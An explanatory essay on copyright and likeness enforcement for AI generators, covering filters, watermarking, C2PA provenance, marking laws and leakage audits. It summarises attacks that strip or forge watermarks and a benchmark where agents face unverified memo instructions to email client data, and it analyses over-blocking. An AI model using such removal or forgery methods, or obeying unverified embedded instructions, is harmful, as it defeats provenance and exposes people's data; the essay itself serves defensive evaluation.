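After ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, launched its video generator Seedance 2.0 in February 2026, users posted clips of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt and of characters from *Star Wars* and *The Lord of the Rings*. Disney sent a cease-and-desist letter. ByteDance replied that it was strengthening its safeguards against unauthorised use, according to Screen Daily. It did not say how, and the Motion Picture Association asked for measures that outsiders could verify, according to the European Commission's IP Helpdesk (2026). On 20 February the association sent its own cease-and-desist letter, alleging "pervasive and widespread infringement". The letter was its first to a major AI company, according to Axios (2026).

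In March, before releasing Seedance internationally in its video editor, CapCut, ByteDance announced that the model would refuse to make videos from pictures or clips containing real faces, and that CapCut would block unauthorised characters (The Next Web, 2026). Blocking every real face is crude but easy to enforce, because the service only has to detect a face, not identify it. The block also stops people from putting their own faces in videos, which Sora's cameos allowed.

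*ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* ties the blocking to CapCut, but says developers can also reach the model through ByteDance's APIs and through other companies. A classifier in the app would not check output generated through those other routes, so the check belongs on the server that runs the model.

ByteDance says newer versions of Seedance have stronger protections, according to the Taiwanese outlet ETtoday (2026), which cites Reuters. The newer versions include Seedance 2.5, released in July 2026 according to AskFuzz, an automated news digest. On 17 August, ByteDance and the Motion Picture Association (MPA) announced a memorandum of understanding. It covers the image and video models that ByteDance offers through TikTok, CapCut and its creative app Dreamina, and commits both sides to keep working together, according to MLex's *ByteDance, US MPA agree AI safeguards to protect film,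 TV intellectual property* (2026). They did not share specific terms, according to Knapp's *MPA and ByteDance Introduce AI Guardrails to Protect Intellectual Property on TikTok* (2026). The studios may have obtained verifiable measures in private, but outsiders have no leakage rate or test to check, and even the public agreement between Anthropic and the music publishers was vague.

### The VN.ai audit

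In October 2026, the startup VN.ai published its first quarterly report on 15 popular image and video generators. Фильм Про (Film Pro), a Russian film site summarising *Deadline*'s coverage, reports that Midjourney v8.1 reproduced studio characters more often than any other model. The auditors used text prompts and, for video, starting images. They also measured "brand safety", or whether a model would put a character into scenes of violence or drug use. Midjourney did so for 37% of text prompts, and MiniMax H3, a Chinese video model, did so in 55% of cases when it started from an image. Seedance 2.5 had improved markedly since the studios' letters.

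All 15 models drew a protected character at least once when the prompt didn't name it. This agrees with the research but is a weak test. A model that drew one in response to 0.5% of descriptions would have a 92% chance of doing so at least once in 500 prompts, so this result can't distinguish a good filter from a bad one. The percentages for individual models would be more informative if the auditors also reported their prompts and their detector's error rate.

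VN.ai also sells these checks. Its software measures how faithfully an output reproduces the original character. Its parent company, ARCOS Labs (2026), says that VN has supplied forensic reports to studios and talent agencies and is exploring trials with major studios. VN stands to gain from a ranking that makes customers worry about leaks, but that is no reason to dismiss the finding about Seedance, which favours a company that the studios had threatened. Nelson Chu, who founded the business, thinks developers tolerate the leaks because famous characters attract paying users. On a related point, the studios suing MiniMax object to an advertising line that promised "a Hollywood studio in your pocket", according to Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation*.

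Midjourney has responded to the lawsuits against it by arguing that it cannot actively police tens of millions of users and relies on notices from copyright owners. The law firm Sterne Kessler observes that Midjourney's existing moderation has hurt it in the case. A company that already screens images for violations of its community standards will find it hard to argue that it can't screen them for copyrighted characters such as Darth Vader.

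### Voices and songs

Music services face the same problem with sound. Audio fingerprinting, which song-identification apps use, recognises a particular recording but not a new performance in the same singer's voice. To detect the voice, the service needs a speaker-recognition model, which turns a voice into a vector and compares it with a reference. Someone has to choose how similar the two must be to count as a match. A third check could compare melodies.

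The law makes similar distinctions. American copyright in a recording doesn't cover an imitation by somebody else, so a singer whose voice a model copies has to rely on other rights. Tennessee passed a law in 2024 that covers such copying. China's Civil Code extends the rules on portraits to voices, according to a presentation about AI songs in the voice of the singer Sun Yanzi, given to WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. When the dispute is about the song itself, courts judge coincidence, common style and short excerpts case by case, often with expert help, according to the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins. A similarity threshold can flag such songs, but it can't decide those questions.

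Suno, which generates complete songs from a text prompt, is the main target of these claims. The major record companies sued it in June 2024, alleging that it had copied their recordings for training and citing its imitations of famous songs as evidence. GEMA, which won a separate case against OpenAI over song lyrics, sued Suno in January 2025 over songs it said closely resembled its members' work. A filter that blocked imitations would help Suno far more with GEMA's complaint than with the record companies' complaint, which concerns training.

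Under the announced terms of Warner's November 2025 settlement with Suno, artists choose whether the service may use their names, voices and compositions, and users on the free plan can play and share songs but not download them. Suno can enforce the download rule exactly, but to honour a singer's refusal it has to recognise the voice even when a user doesn't name the singer and asks only for a "smoky contralto, 1980s ballad".

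Services that clone a voice from an uploaded sample have an easier job, because they can ask the uploader to read a random sentence aloud and refuse the sample if the voices don't match.

### Blocking what the law allows

All these systems detect who is in a picture, but whether the picture is lawful often depends on its purpose. A cartoonist may put a studio's mouse on a picket line to mock the studio's treatment of its animators, and a critic may need the same picture to illustrate a review. American fair use can protect both, and EU law has exceptions for criticism and parody. Because a classifier detects only the character, it gives the cartoon the same score as a counterfeit birthday card.

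Filters that match descriptions can also block legitimate uses. Hoag and colleagues' keywords for Wonder Woman include a tiara, Amazonian armour and a Greek-inspired design, which an illustrator might use for Queen Hippolyta in a book of Greek myths. A service that refuses the prompt blocks a character some 2,500 years older than the comic. Some people also look or sound like a star. A face filter that stops a man from using his own photograph because he resembles Brad Pitt protects nobody. The remedy is a credential that proves the face is the user's own, as Sora's users did. The service should then not refuse them for resembling someone else.

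Studios can reasonably reply to concerns about parody that a refusal by one AI tool doesn't stop anyone from drawing the cartoon by hand. Refusing to draw a picture also restricts people less than deleting one they have already published. But these tools most help people who can't draw, who have no alternative if every large service adopts the same block. A deployer can respect both interests by being strict about ordinary pictures of the character and letting users contest refusals.

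EU law forbids sites that host users' uploads from letting their copyright filters block lawful quotation, criticism or parody, and it requires a human to review complaints. These rules don't cover AI generators as such, but they offer a model for them. Musicians already know what happens without such safeguards. 404 Media's coverage, which includes Koebler's *AI-Powered Copyright Hell* (2026), describes a musician whose five-year-old recording was claimed by a company founded only last year, and who could not reach a human.

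Appeals also produce data on wrong refusals, which most tests lack. Every prompt in Hoag and colleagues' benchmark aims at protected content, so a service that refused everything would look perfect. Since few ordinary requests involve any given character, even a small false-positive rate can mean more wrong refusals than right ones. A deployer that records which refusals its reviewers overturn can notice this and adjust the threshold.

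### The studio's character

The studio's licence doesn't specify how closely a lookalike may resemble the character. The two sides can settle this before they sign by reviewing a few hundred test images. The deployer generates some from the character's name, some from descriptions of its ears, gloves and colours, and some of unrelated cartoon animals. The studio's staff mark each image as the character or not. The images they disagree on are the borderline cases, which help the parties choose a threshold they can both defend. Because the deployer has to recognise only one character, it can check whether each output shows that character, using the studio's reference drawings for comparison.

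The server would then run these steps:

```
permitted = consumer account AND user declares personal use
if permitted AND the request names or describes the character:
    load the character's adapter
otherwise:
    leave the adapter off, and add the character to the negative prompt
check the finished picture against the studio's reference drawings
if it shows the character AND NOT permitted:
    redraw once; if the character is still there, withhold the picture
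    and offer a human review
if it shows the character AND permitted:
    display it in the app with no download button
```

The marketing employee has asked for a newsletter picture, so the adapter stays off and she gets a generic cartoon animal on the picket line. If she describes the character's gloves and ears, the base model may still draw the character from its web training data, so the final check runs even with the adapter off. A false alarm means she has to have the picture redrawn and perhaps wait for the reviewer.

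A blogger who asks for a picture of the character picketing the studio's gates is a harder case. The licence doesn't cover his request because his purpose isn't personal, but he may not need a licence. A reviewer who agrees that he doesn't can release the picture without the adapter, as long as the contract with the studio allows refusals to be reviewed. The studio might resist that clause, so it would be better to settle it before signing than to argue about it over a particular cartoon.

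The same contract should cover the context in which characters appear. The licence permits personal images and has no terms on violence or drugs, so an image of a children's character holding a syringe would pass every step above. If the studio objects to such images, the deployer needs a separate scene classifier with its own threshold.

The service also needs to check uploads. The marketing employee could legitimately make the character at home on a consumer account, take a screenshot, and upload it at work with the words "put this animal on a picket line". That text doesn't name or describe the character. If the service runs its recognition step only on finished pictures, it will spend compute generating a picture that it then refuses, so it should first compare the uploaded picture with the studio's drawings.

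## Marking and tracking outputs after they leave the service

The deployer's checks run only on its own service, so they don't apply if the marketing employee takes her screenshot to a rival image generator or prints it on a poster. Marks can still help someone who finds a file later to detect that an AI system made it, trace it to a service or an account, or refuse to process it. They don't stop a model from generating anything, and they help only if somebody looks for them and acts on the result.

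### A watermark in the choice of words

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in which words the model picks. The best-known method comes from Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. Before the model picks each token, the program does this:

```
seed       = secret key combined with the previous token
green list = a random half of the vocabulary, fixed by that seed
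add 2 to the model's raw score for every green token
```

Adding 2 to the raw score of each green token multiplies the odds of choosing a green token by about 7.4, so if green tokens had half the probability before, they now have 88%. Readers usually don't notice, because the green list changes with every token and most sentences leave several good words to choose from.

A detector with the key rebuilds each green list and counts. Suppose it examines 200 tokens. Unmarked text should contain about 100 green ones, and this text contains 130:

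```
z = (130 − 100) ÷ √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 30 ÷ 7.07 ≈ 4.2
```

About one in 90,000 unmarked passages would score this high. For a given share of green tokens, the score grows with the square root of the length, so a short passage is much weaker evidence. At the same 65% share, a 50-word passage (about 67 tokens) scores only 2.5, which about one in 140 unmarked passages would reach.

Quotations are even harder to watermark because the program can't favour green words without misquoting the source. The publisher's own sentences would therefore carry almost no watermark. The method does work on the assistant's summaries, but the licence already allows those.

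Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text marks text by changing how each token is picked, without adding to the model's token scores. The model draws several candidate tokens from its own probabilities and puts them through a knockout tournament. In each round, a secret key and the last few tokens determine a pseudo-random score for every candidate, and the higher score wins. A detector later checks whether the text contains more high-scoring tokens than chance would produce. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) compared marked and unmarked answers across about 20 million Gemini responses and found no meaningful difference in users' ratings.

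### Pictures and sound

The image version of SynthID uses two neural networks that Google trained together. One makes tiny changes to the pixels and the other learns to recognise them, including after cropping, filtering and compression. For audio, SynthID converts the sound to a spectrogram, a picture of which frequencies are present at each moment. It adds the mark to the spectrogram and converts it back to sound.

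Other methods put the mark in the random noise an image generator starts from. A detector runs the noise-removal steps backwards to estimate the starting noise, then checks it for the mark. This kind of watermark affects the picture's composition as well as its pixels, which makes it harder to remove with small edits.

### Removing a mark and forging one

Light editing weakens a text watermark disproportionately because a token counts as green only in relation to the token before it, so changing one token spoils two checks. If a user replaces a random quarter of the tokens, only 56% of the checks survive, and the 200-token passage scores about 2.4 instead of 4.2. An 800-token passage edited the same way would still score about 4.8. This is consistent with a follow-up study by Kirchenbauer and his co-authors, in which detection after paraphrasing took about 800 tokens on average at a false-positive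 rate of 1 in 100,000.

A user who deliberately tries to remove the watermark is more likely to succeed. Diaa, Aremu and Lukas (2025) trained small paraphrasing models to defeat watermarks. The models evaded every scheme tested, including schemes they had not been trained against, and training took less than seven hours on one GPU.

In a regeneration attack on an image watermark, the attacker adds noise to the image and has a different image generator remove the noise, which redraws the pixels and destroys the watermark. *UnMarker* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2025) instead alters the frequencies where watermarks have to be hidden. Across seven schemes, the highest detection rate after the attack was 43%. Wen and colleagues (2025) tested nine audio watermarking schemes and found none that withstood every distortion they tried.

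Attackers can also forge a service's mark by copying it onto something the service never made. Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024) queried watermarked language models, estimated their green lists, and then wrote text that passed as the models' own. The attack cost under $50 and worked more than 80% of the time. Müller and colleagues (2025) forged starting-noise watermarks using a single marked picture and an unrelated image generator. A forged mark could make a genuine news photograph look AI-generated, or make a deployer seem responsible for a picture of the studio's character that came from somewhere else.

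Because marks can be removed or forged, a missing mark proves very little, and a mark that is present is good evidence only if nobody had much reason to forge it. Public detectors make both removal and forgery easier, because an attacker can keep editing an output until the detector's result changes. Providers in Europe now have to offer such detectors.

### What C2PA signs

Provenance metadata, by contrast, is easy to remove but hard to forge. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes the main standard. The standard's record, called a manifest, contains statements about the file, such as "an AI model generated this picture", and a hash, a short code computed from the file that no longer matches if anyone alters it. The company whose software or camera made the file signs the manifest with a private key. Software that checks the file uses a certificate to match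 the key to the company's name.

A valid signature shows that the key holder attached the statements to that exact file, but not that the statements are true or that the signer owns the copyright. In 2025 a photographer found that Nikon's Z6III camera could be made to sign a picture it had not taken, and Nikon revoked the certificates it had issued.

The Creator Assertions Working Group, a separate body, defines the manifest entry that records permissions for data mining, training and input to a model. Each permission can be "allowed", "not allowed" or "constrained", and "constrained" can include an explanation of the terms. The studio could set training to "not allowed" and input to "constrained", with a reference to its licence. If the marketing employee then uploaded the original file to a rival generator, that service could read the entry and refuse the file, but nothing in the file would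 force it to.

Screenshots don't include the original file's C2PA manifest, and many platforms delete the manifest when they resize an upload. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded a Sora video with C2PA metadata to eight social platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that it wasn't real. When the manifest is deleted, any "no AI training" statement in it is lost too, so the image reaches crawlers with no stated terms.

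Deleting rights information can be unlawful. Mezzi, Mertzani and colleagues (2025), in *Who Owns the Output?*, point out that two international copyright treaties require countries to provide remedies against people who knowingly remove it without authority. But a claimant must also show that the remover knew, or had reason to know, that the removal would help or hide an infringement. A platform that strips metadata from every upload to save space will probably say it did not have infringement in mind.

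### Finding the record again

A service can keep a copy of an output's manifest in a registry, as in Content ARCs. Anyone who finds the file without its manifest can then look up the copy using a hidden watermark or a fingerprint. C2PA calls this link between file and manifest a soft binding.

A watermark link combines a record that is hard to forge with a mark that is harder to strip, but the watermark itself can be forged. Someone could copy the identifier from a freely licensed picture onto the studio's character, and the lookup would return the wrong terms. The registry should also store a fingerprint of the original and reject a match if the two pictures look different.

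Anyone who finds an output also has to know which registry to query. A fact checker has the equivalent problem with detectors, and has to try each company's in turn. According to IPTC (2026), signatories of the EU's code of practice on marking must solve this by 2 February 2027, either by sending queries through a shared standard or by adding a public signpost to the content.

### Marks that identify the customer

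A service can also give every account its own mark, so that a leaked file can be traced to whoever generated it. Suppose someone sells T-shirts with the studio's character and the studio wants to know which of the assistant's 10 million accounts the picture came from. A 24-bit identifier is enough, because it has 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible values.

If the mark holds only a 24-bit account number, a decoder that always returns 24 bits would return some number for any picture, including unmarked ones. About 60% of the possible numbers belong to real accounts, so innocent people would be accused. Adding 32 check bits reduces the chance that an unmarked picture is matched to an account to about 1 in 7 billion, but the extra bits make the mark harder to hide and easier to damage.

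The same problem arises sooner with text. If each of a million accounts had its own green-list key, the detector would have to try every key on a leaked passage. At a score of 4.2, about 11 innocent accounts would match by chance. Keeping the chance of any false match below 1 in 1,000 requires a score of about 6, which takes roughly 400 tokens at the 65% share used above. A leaked penalty clause is far shorter, so the company would do better to check its retrieval logs for who asked about it.

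Alternatively, the service can leave the file unmarked and store a fingerprint of each output with the account that received it. IPTC lists fingerprinting or logging as an optional measure in the EU code. Removal attacks defeat this method less often because there is no mark to remove, though heavy editing can still prevent a match. Either method traces an output to an account rather than a person, and users share logins.

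Putting a permanent account number in every picture creates a considerable privacy risk, because anyone who can decode it can link a person's work account to pictures they posted under a pseudonym. The blogger who drew the studio's character picketing its gates would have good reason to worry, since the studio might ask for his name. A deployer can reduce the risk by giving each file a random number, keeping the list that links numbers to accounts on its own server, and deleting entries after a fixed period. The public detector should report only that the file came from the service. The deployer should also tell users that the mark exists and who can order the deployer to reveal an account. According to IPTC, the code encourages signatories to keep sensitive details out of the signed metadata unless they are strictly necessary or the user asks for them.

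### Services that keep the output inside

Some music services avoid much of this by keeping the output inside the service. The law firm Venable calls these "walled gardens" in *From Litigation to Deals* (2026) and suggests them for fan tools, where nobody may export or sell a track without the licence holder's review. Professionals need files they can edit and deliver, so the firm proposes separate permissions for playback within the service, personal export and commercial use.

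Udio, which generates songs from text prompts, settled with Universal Music in October 2025 and switched off downloads. After customers complained, it gave them two days to download songs they had already made. Suno agreed to looser limits with Warner the following month. Under that deal, free users cannot download songs, and paying users get a monthly download allowance and can buy more.

Klay has licences from all three major labels and their publishing arms, and trains only on licensed music, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Generated Music Poses Legal Quandaries Around Transparency* (2026). It presents itself as an interactive way to listen, but it still needs limits on output.

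A download limit restricts how many files leave the service, but not how many copies people make afterwards, so even one downloaded song can spread widely. Users can also record whatever they can hear, so a hidden watermark that survives recording is useful even in a closed service. The same applies to the studio's picture, which anyone can photograph even though the assistant displays it without a download button.

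### Paying for influence

Marks connect an output to the service or person that made it. Mezzi and colleagues call this "attribution", and they use the same word for connecting an output to the training works behind it, which songwriters need if they are to be paid. In July 2026, SOCAN, the Canadian body that collects royalties for more than 200,000 songwriters, composers and publishers, made an agreement with the start-up Musical AI on this second kind of attribution. According to ArtistDirect's *SOCAN Partners with Musical AI to Secure Songwriter Rights in AI-Generated Music* (2026), creators must opt in before an AI system uses their work. Musical AI then estimates how much each source contributed to a generated track and produces a report that SOCAN can use to calculate payments. The two will also test Musical AI's system for recording consent.

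It is hard to define what "contributed" means. One natural definition measures how the output would change if the developer retrained the model without a particular song. But if the training set contains two nearly identical recordings, removing either one changes nothing, because the model still learns from the other. Both score zero, even though removing the pair would change the output a lot. Other definitions split the credit between them, but no measurement can show which split is fair.

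Small influence scores also cause disputes over whom to pay. For example, the ten most influential songs might account for 3% of the measured influence on a track, with millions of others sharing the remaining 97%. Paying only the owners of those ten would give them all the money for 3% of the influence, but paying everyone would produce sums too small to transfer. Mezzi and colleagues conclude that techniques guaranteeing complete attribution don't yet exist.

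Rough scores may still be good enough for dividing royalties. Collecting societies have long used samples of what stations played to divide broadcast income, and members accept some error in return for getting paid. The parties could agree on a method, test it on models with a known training set, and let members challenge the results. Scores shouldn't be used to decide anything else. A high score doesn't prove infringement, since influence can be a matter of rhythm or genre, and using a work without permission is still unlicensed even if the score is low.

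### The marking duties now in force

The EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark their output since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December, under an amendment published on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law database. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

The duty to mark AI output covers text, images, audio and video. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) state that marking alone is not enough, because people who see the content must also have a way to detect the mark. The marking and detection solution must be effective, reliable, robust against ordinary edits and deliberate attacks, and interoperable with other companies' systems, as far as this is technically feasible. IPTC says no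 current technology meets all four requirements.

A voluntary code of practice sets out the details. It generally requires several layers of marking because no single technique is sufficient, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. Signatories add signed metadata and a hidden watermark, offer a free detector, and keep existing marks when a user uploads marked content for their system to transform. Their terms must also forbid users to remove the marks deliberately. IPTC notes that the code doesn't name C2PA but that no other technology fits the metadata rule. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the European Commission (2026). Midjourney, ByteDance and Suno are not on its list. They have the same legal duty but must show in some other way that they meet it.

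Social platforms are harder to hold to this because the Commission's guidelines say that a platform that only distributes other people's AI content is not liable under the Act. The guidelines still strongly encourage such platforms to preserve the marks.

California's AI Transparency Act also took effect in August 2026. *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), from Senator Josh Becker's office, gives 1 August, but the legislature's summary of the bill that set the date, on BillSponsor's *California Assembly Bill 853*, gives 2 August. The act covers images, video and audio but not text. The September version on Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3* required a hidden mark giving the provider's name, the system and its version, the time, and a unique identifier. It also required providers to revoke a licence within 96 hours of learning that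 the licensee had disabled the marks.

The state then amended the Act on 30 September, with immediate effect. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), the Act used to cover only systems with more than a million monthly users, but now covers any generative system publicly accessible in California. The amendment also rewrote the duties on detection, provenance and licensees, so a deployer should check the new text before relying on the details above.

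| Date | Place | What applies |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | EU | Providers must mark output from new systems |
| August 2026 | California | Large providers must mark images, video and audio |
| 30 September 2026 | California | The user threshold disappears |
| 2 December 2026 | EU | Providers must mark output from older systems too |
| 1 January 2027 | California | Large platforms must detect provenance data and let users inspect it |
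| 2 February 2027 | EU | Signatories of the code must make their detectors interoperable |
| 2028 | California | New cameras and other capture devices must offer provenance marks |

A deployer that offers the hypothetical assistant in the EU under its own name counts as a provider, even if it bought the model elsewhere. It may rely on the model developer's marks but remains responsible for them. The summary of the dock strike needs a mark. A quotation alone probably doesn't, since the guidelines exclude output that only reproduces existing content. The studio's picture needs one even though the app has no download button, because the guidelines relax the requirement for closed environments only when the generator is built into a physical product, such as a car's navigation system.

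Neither law requires a mark to include the terms of a licence. A picture of the studio's character could be labelled as AI-generated, comply with both laws, and still reach a T-shirt printer with nothing to show that the studio allowed only personal use. The deployer has to add the licence terms itself, as a C2PA permission entry with a copy in a registry, and the contract with the studio should require this.

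## Testing whether the enforcement holds

The invented assistant now has a permission check, a copy filter, a character detector and removable weights. Researchers have tested controls like these one at a time, but the publisher, the studio and the company need to know how often the whole system breaks their licences, and users need to know how often it refuses them something they are allowed to have. A deployer can measure both rates in the same test.

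### Building the test

The deployer first lists the scopes, using the rules it agreed with each rightsholder, not the wording of the licences. It then makes a table of users against material and writes requests for each cell, some the assistant should fulfil and some it should not.

| User | Publisher's archive | Studio's character | Company's contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriber in marketing | Allowed: a 50-word quotation. Not allowed: the whole article | Allowed: some other cartoon animal for the newsletter. Not allowed: the character | Allowed: what late-delivery clauses usually say. Not allowed: the company's own penalty |
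| Lawyer without a subscription | Allowed: facts about the strike from open sources. Not allowed: a 50-word quotation | Allowed: some other cartoon animal for a slide. Not allowed: the character | Allowed: the penalty, in a private chat. Not allowed: the penalty, in a group chat with marketing |

Tests for a user with no rights to the contracts also need to include requests that the user is permitted to make. If the assistant won't tell a marketing employee without those rights what late-delivery clauses usually say, the filter is too broad.

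The most informative tests use pairs of requests that differ by a single fact. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) contains 135 such pairs for AI agents at an invented consulting firm. In one pair, a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in a memo, which include emailing a client's contact list to a colleague. The memo's text is identical both times, but a header added by the system names either a verified colleague or an unverified outsider as its author. The agent passes only if it sends the list when the author is verified and does not send it when the author is unverified, so an agent that always refuses or always obeys scores zero. For the invented assistant, the deployer could request the same quotation just before and just after midnight on 31 December 2027.

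The deployer also has to define a leak before testing. For the archive, a leak could be 51 consecutive words of its text. For the contracts, it should be the penalty in any form, including "€40,000 on a €1 million order". The scoring has to cover everything the system sends out. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) tests whether agents disclose a person's age, gender, income bracket or occupation, but only in the data they pass to tools, not in the visible reply. In the assistant, the same check would apply to web search terms and links.

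The deployer next sets the adversary's budget. An ordinary user might get one message per item, a curious user ten rephrasings, and a determined user 1,000 queries from several accounts and a week of work. If the weights might leak, the budget should include further training, as in the test of GRAM. The deployer then runs every request several times and reports the leakage rate and the false-positive rate together for each cell and budget. For a determined user, it should count the articles recovered within the budget, because a patient attacker can recover many articles even when the leakage rate per message is low.

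### Ten million requests a day

Suppose the service receives 10 million requests a day and 0.1% are out of scope. The controls catch 95% of those and wrongly block 1% of the permitted requests.

| | Blocked | Answered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of scope | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Permitted | 99,900 | 9,890,100 | 9,990,000 |

About 91% of the 109,400 blocked requests were lawful. This problem would not show up in a test set with equal numbers of permitted and forbidden requests, where 99% of the same controls' blocks would be correct. Overall accuracy is also misleading, because these controls make the right decision 99.0% of the time, while a service that blocked nothing would be right 99.9% of the time.

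The deployer would have to cut the false-positive rate from 1% to about 0.095% to make even half of the blocks correct. Running each filter only where it could matter, such as checking for the character only in pictures, will usually help more than adjusting a threshold.

### What zero leaks in 3,000 attempts means

A test with no leaks only puts an upper limit on the leakage rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no leaks in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 3,000 attempts, that chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%, so the deployer can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 0.1%. A rate of 0.1% would still mean 10 leaks a day on the traffic above. A single leak in the 3,000 attempts would raise the limit to about 0.16%. Lowering the limit to 0.01% takes 30,000 attempts without a leak.

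The limit holds only for requests like the ones tested, and only if the attempts are independent. Rewording one question 3,000 times is closer to making one attempt than 3,000.

The matrix also grows quickly. Two hundred rightsholders and ten subscription tiers make 2,000 cells, so running 3,000 attempts in each would take 6 million attempts. If the deployer spread 3,000 attempts at random over the matrix, any given cell would have a 22% chance of going untested. A single misconfigured cell could leak on every attempt and add only 0.05 percentage points to the overall leak rate.

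It helps to test the code separately from the model. The code that looks up the rule for each rightsholder and tier gives the same result every time, so one permitted and one forbidden request per combination, or 4,000 in all, will find most wrong settings. The copy filter's ability to recognise a disguised article doesn't depend on the subscriber's tier, so the deployer can pool the tiers and use its thousands of attempts to test the filter.

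### Two layers that fail together

If two layers each miss 5% of out-of-scope requests and their failures are independent, together they miss 0.25%, or 25 requests a day in the example. If they fail on the same requests, they miss 5%, or 500 a day, and the second layer adds nothing.

In practice, the layers' failures partly overlap, and often the overlap is large. Suppose 4% of out-of-scope requests ask for a translated article, and neither the request filter nor the copy filter can catch any of them. The two filters together will miss about 4%, even if together they catch everything else. A list of forbidden names and a model that rewrites prompts are also likely to fail together, since both depend on the user's words. The permission check before a search and the copy filter after the answer have less in common.

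The deployer should run the same out-of-scope requests with each layer switched off in turn and count how many get past both, rather than multiply the two layers' miss rates. It also has to add together the permitted requests that each layer wrongly blocks. If each layer blocks a different 1% of 9.99 million permitted requests a day, users lose 199,800 answers.

### Permissioned LLMs

Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025), in *Permissioned LLMs*, turned this comparison of users into a formal audit for models fine-tuned on an organisation's data. They call a set of records that require the same credentials a security domain, so the company's contracts would be one domain and its sales reports another. Access control is correct if every answer uses only the base model and weights trained on the user's own domains. A developer can prove that about a design, but a proof won't find a bug in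 the code, so the researchers also define something to measure:

```
access advantage = average, over questions about the user's domains, of
    (relevance of the answer with the user's domains active)
  − (relevance of the answer with other domains active)
```

Relevance is a score from 0 to 1, such as accuracy. The system achieves an access advantage of α if the average difference in relevance between the user's domains and the other domains is at least α. The other domains must not overlap with the user's, because overlap shrinks the difference for reasons unrelated to enforcement.

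To test whether the enforcement holds, an auditor logs in as a lawyer and asks about a contract, then logs in as a marketing employee and asks the same question. The auditor compares the two answers and repeats the test with other pairs of users. This requires the ability to log in as any user, which ordinary users don't have.

Jayaraman and colleagues propose two versions of the measure. The Utility Gap Index (UGI) is the difference in answer quality between adapters. If the contracts adapter answers 60% of contract questions correctly and the sales adapter 10%, the gap is 0.5. The Domain Distinguishability Index (DDI) uses membership inference, an attack that estimates whether a model was trained on a text, for instance from how well the model predicts it. With the contracts adapter on, the auditor runs the attack on a mixture of contracts and sales reports. The main DDI score is the probability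 that the attack ranks a random contract above a random sales report, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on five data sets, with one low-rank adapter per domain. When users had one domain each, the attack that compares the fine-tuned model with its base model scored between 0.98 and 1.00 on every data set. The utility gap varied much more. It reached about 0.5 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions in ten subjects, but was close to zero on a medical set that the researchers had divided by clustering similar articles, because an adapter trained on one cluster did about as well on the others. As a baseline, they trained one adapter on all the domains and added an instruction such as "use domain 1" to the prompt. This scored between 0.50 and 0.59 on DDI, hardly better than guessing, although they say other prompts might work better.

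Users with several domains are harder to serve, and the paper compares three designs for them. The table shows results for Llama when each user had two domains. The news set consists of Reuters articles, and the DDI column for that set uses the simplest attack.

| Design | How it combines domains | Accuracy gap, SimpleQA | Accuracy gap, news | DDI, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activate | Switches on both adapters and averages their outputs | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.96 |
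| Merge | Combines the two adapters into one in advance | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.90 |
| Union | Trains a new adapter on both domains' data | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.98 |

Activate broke down when users had access to more than two domains. Union kept its gap with four or more domains, but it needs an adapter for every combination of domains that some user holds. The researchers ran each setting once, and their designs don't support deep hierarchies of overlapping domains.

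They prefer DDI because it stays high even when answers are poor. A rightsholder should be more careful with it, because a high score means that the adapter has fitted its training texts closely, which is a concern for a publisher that permits only 50-word quotations. The SimpleQA utility gap has a similar weakness. It must come from questions the adapters trained on, because their accuracy on new questions was only 2% to 3%.

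The difference in scores between users with and without access also doesn't show how much a system leaks. A system that answers 90% of contract questions for lawyers and 40% for everyone else has the same gap as one that answers 60% and 10%, but it leaks four times as much. The audit and UGI both use the absolute difference, so a system that had swapped two departments' adapters would pass. An auditor should therefore also report the leakage rate for users without access.

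Later work shows how easy these scores are to misread. *PermDoRA* (Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues, 2026) used both measures with a different type of adapter. Its merged adapters scored about 0.61 on DDI for SimpleQA, compared with 0.92 for Jayaraman and colleagues' merged adapters on the same base model with a closely related attack. But *PermDoRA* treats a score above 0.5 as evidence of weak privacy, whereas the original paper treats a high score as good enforcement. Both readings make sense, since an adapter whose output clearly reflects its own domain also reveals what it was trained on. *PermDoRA* concludes that its framework does not provide strict isolation.

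### Benchmarks for removing copied text

Wei, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models*, compared ways to stop a model from reproducing listed works. A good method should reduce copying, preserve the model's knowledge of the facts in those works and not slow the model down. For the test on memorised news, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the articles so that it could reproduce them.

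| Method | Win rate against copying | Score on facts in the articles | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6% | 40.5 | 1.00 |
| Instruction in the system prompt | 54.1% | 33.4 | 1.00 |
| Filter for exact sequences | 24.8% | 36.2 | 0.94 |
| Steering away from the listed text | 41.7% | 40.5 | 0.53 |
| Unlearning by preference training | 66.2% | 28.3 | 1.00 |
| Unlearning by gradient difference | 64.1% | 16.9 | 1.00 |

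The win rate is the chance that a method beats another randomly chosen method on one of eight measures of similarity. It ranks the methods but doesn't measure how many of a publisher's articles the model still reproduces. The 40.5 for steering also overstates its performance, because the score fell to 5.7 when steering was active during the fact questions. The filter did poorly partly because it missed text that the model produced with misspellings and extra spaces. Llama 2 is an old model, so the ranking may not hold today, but the three criteria are still the right ones.
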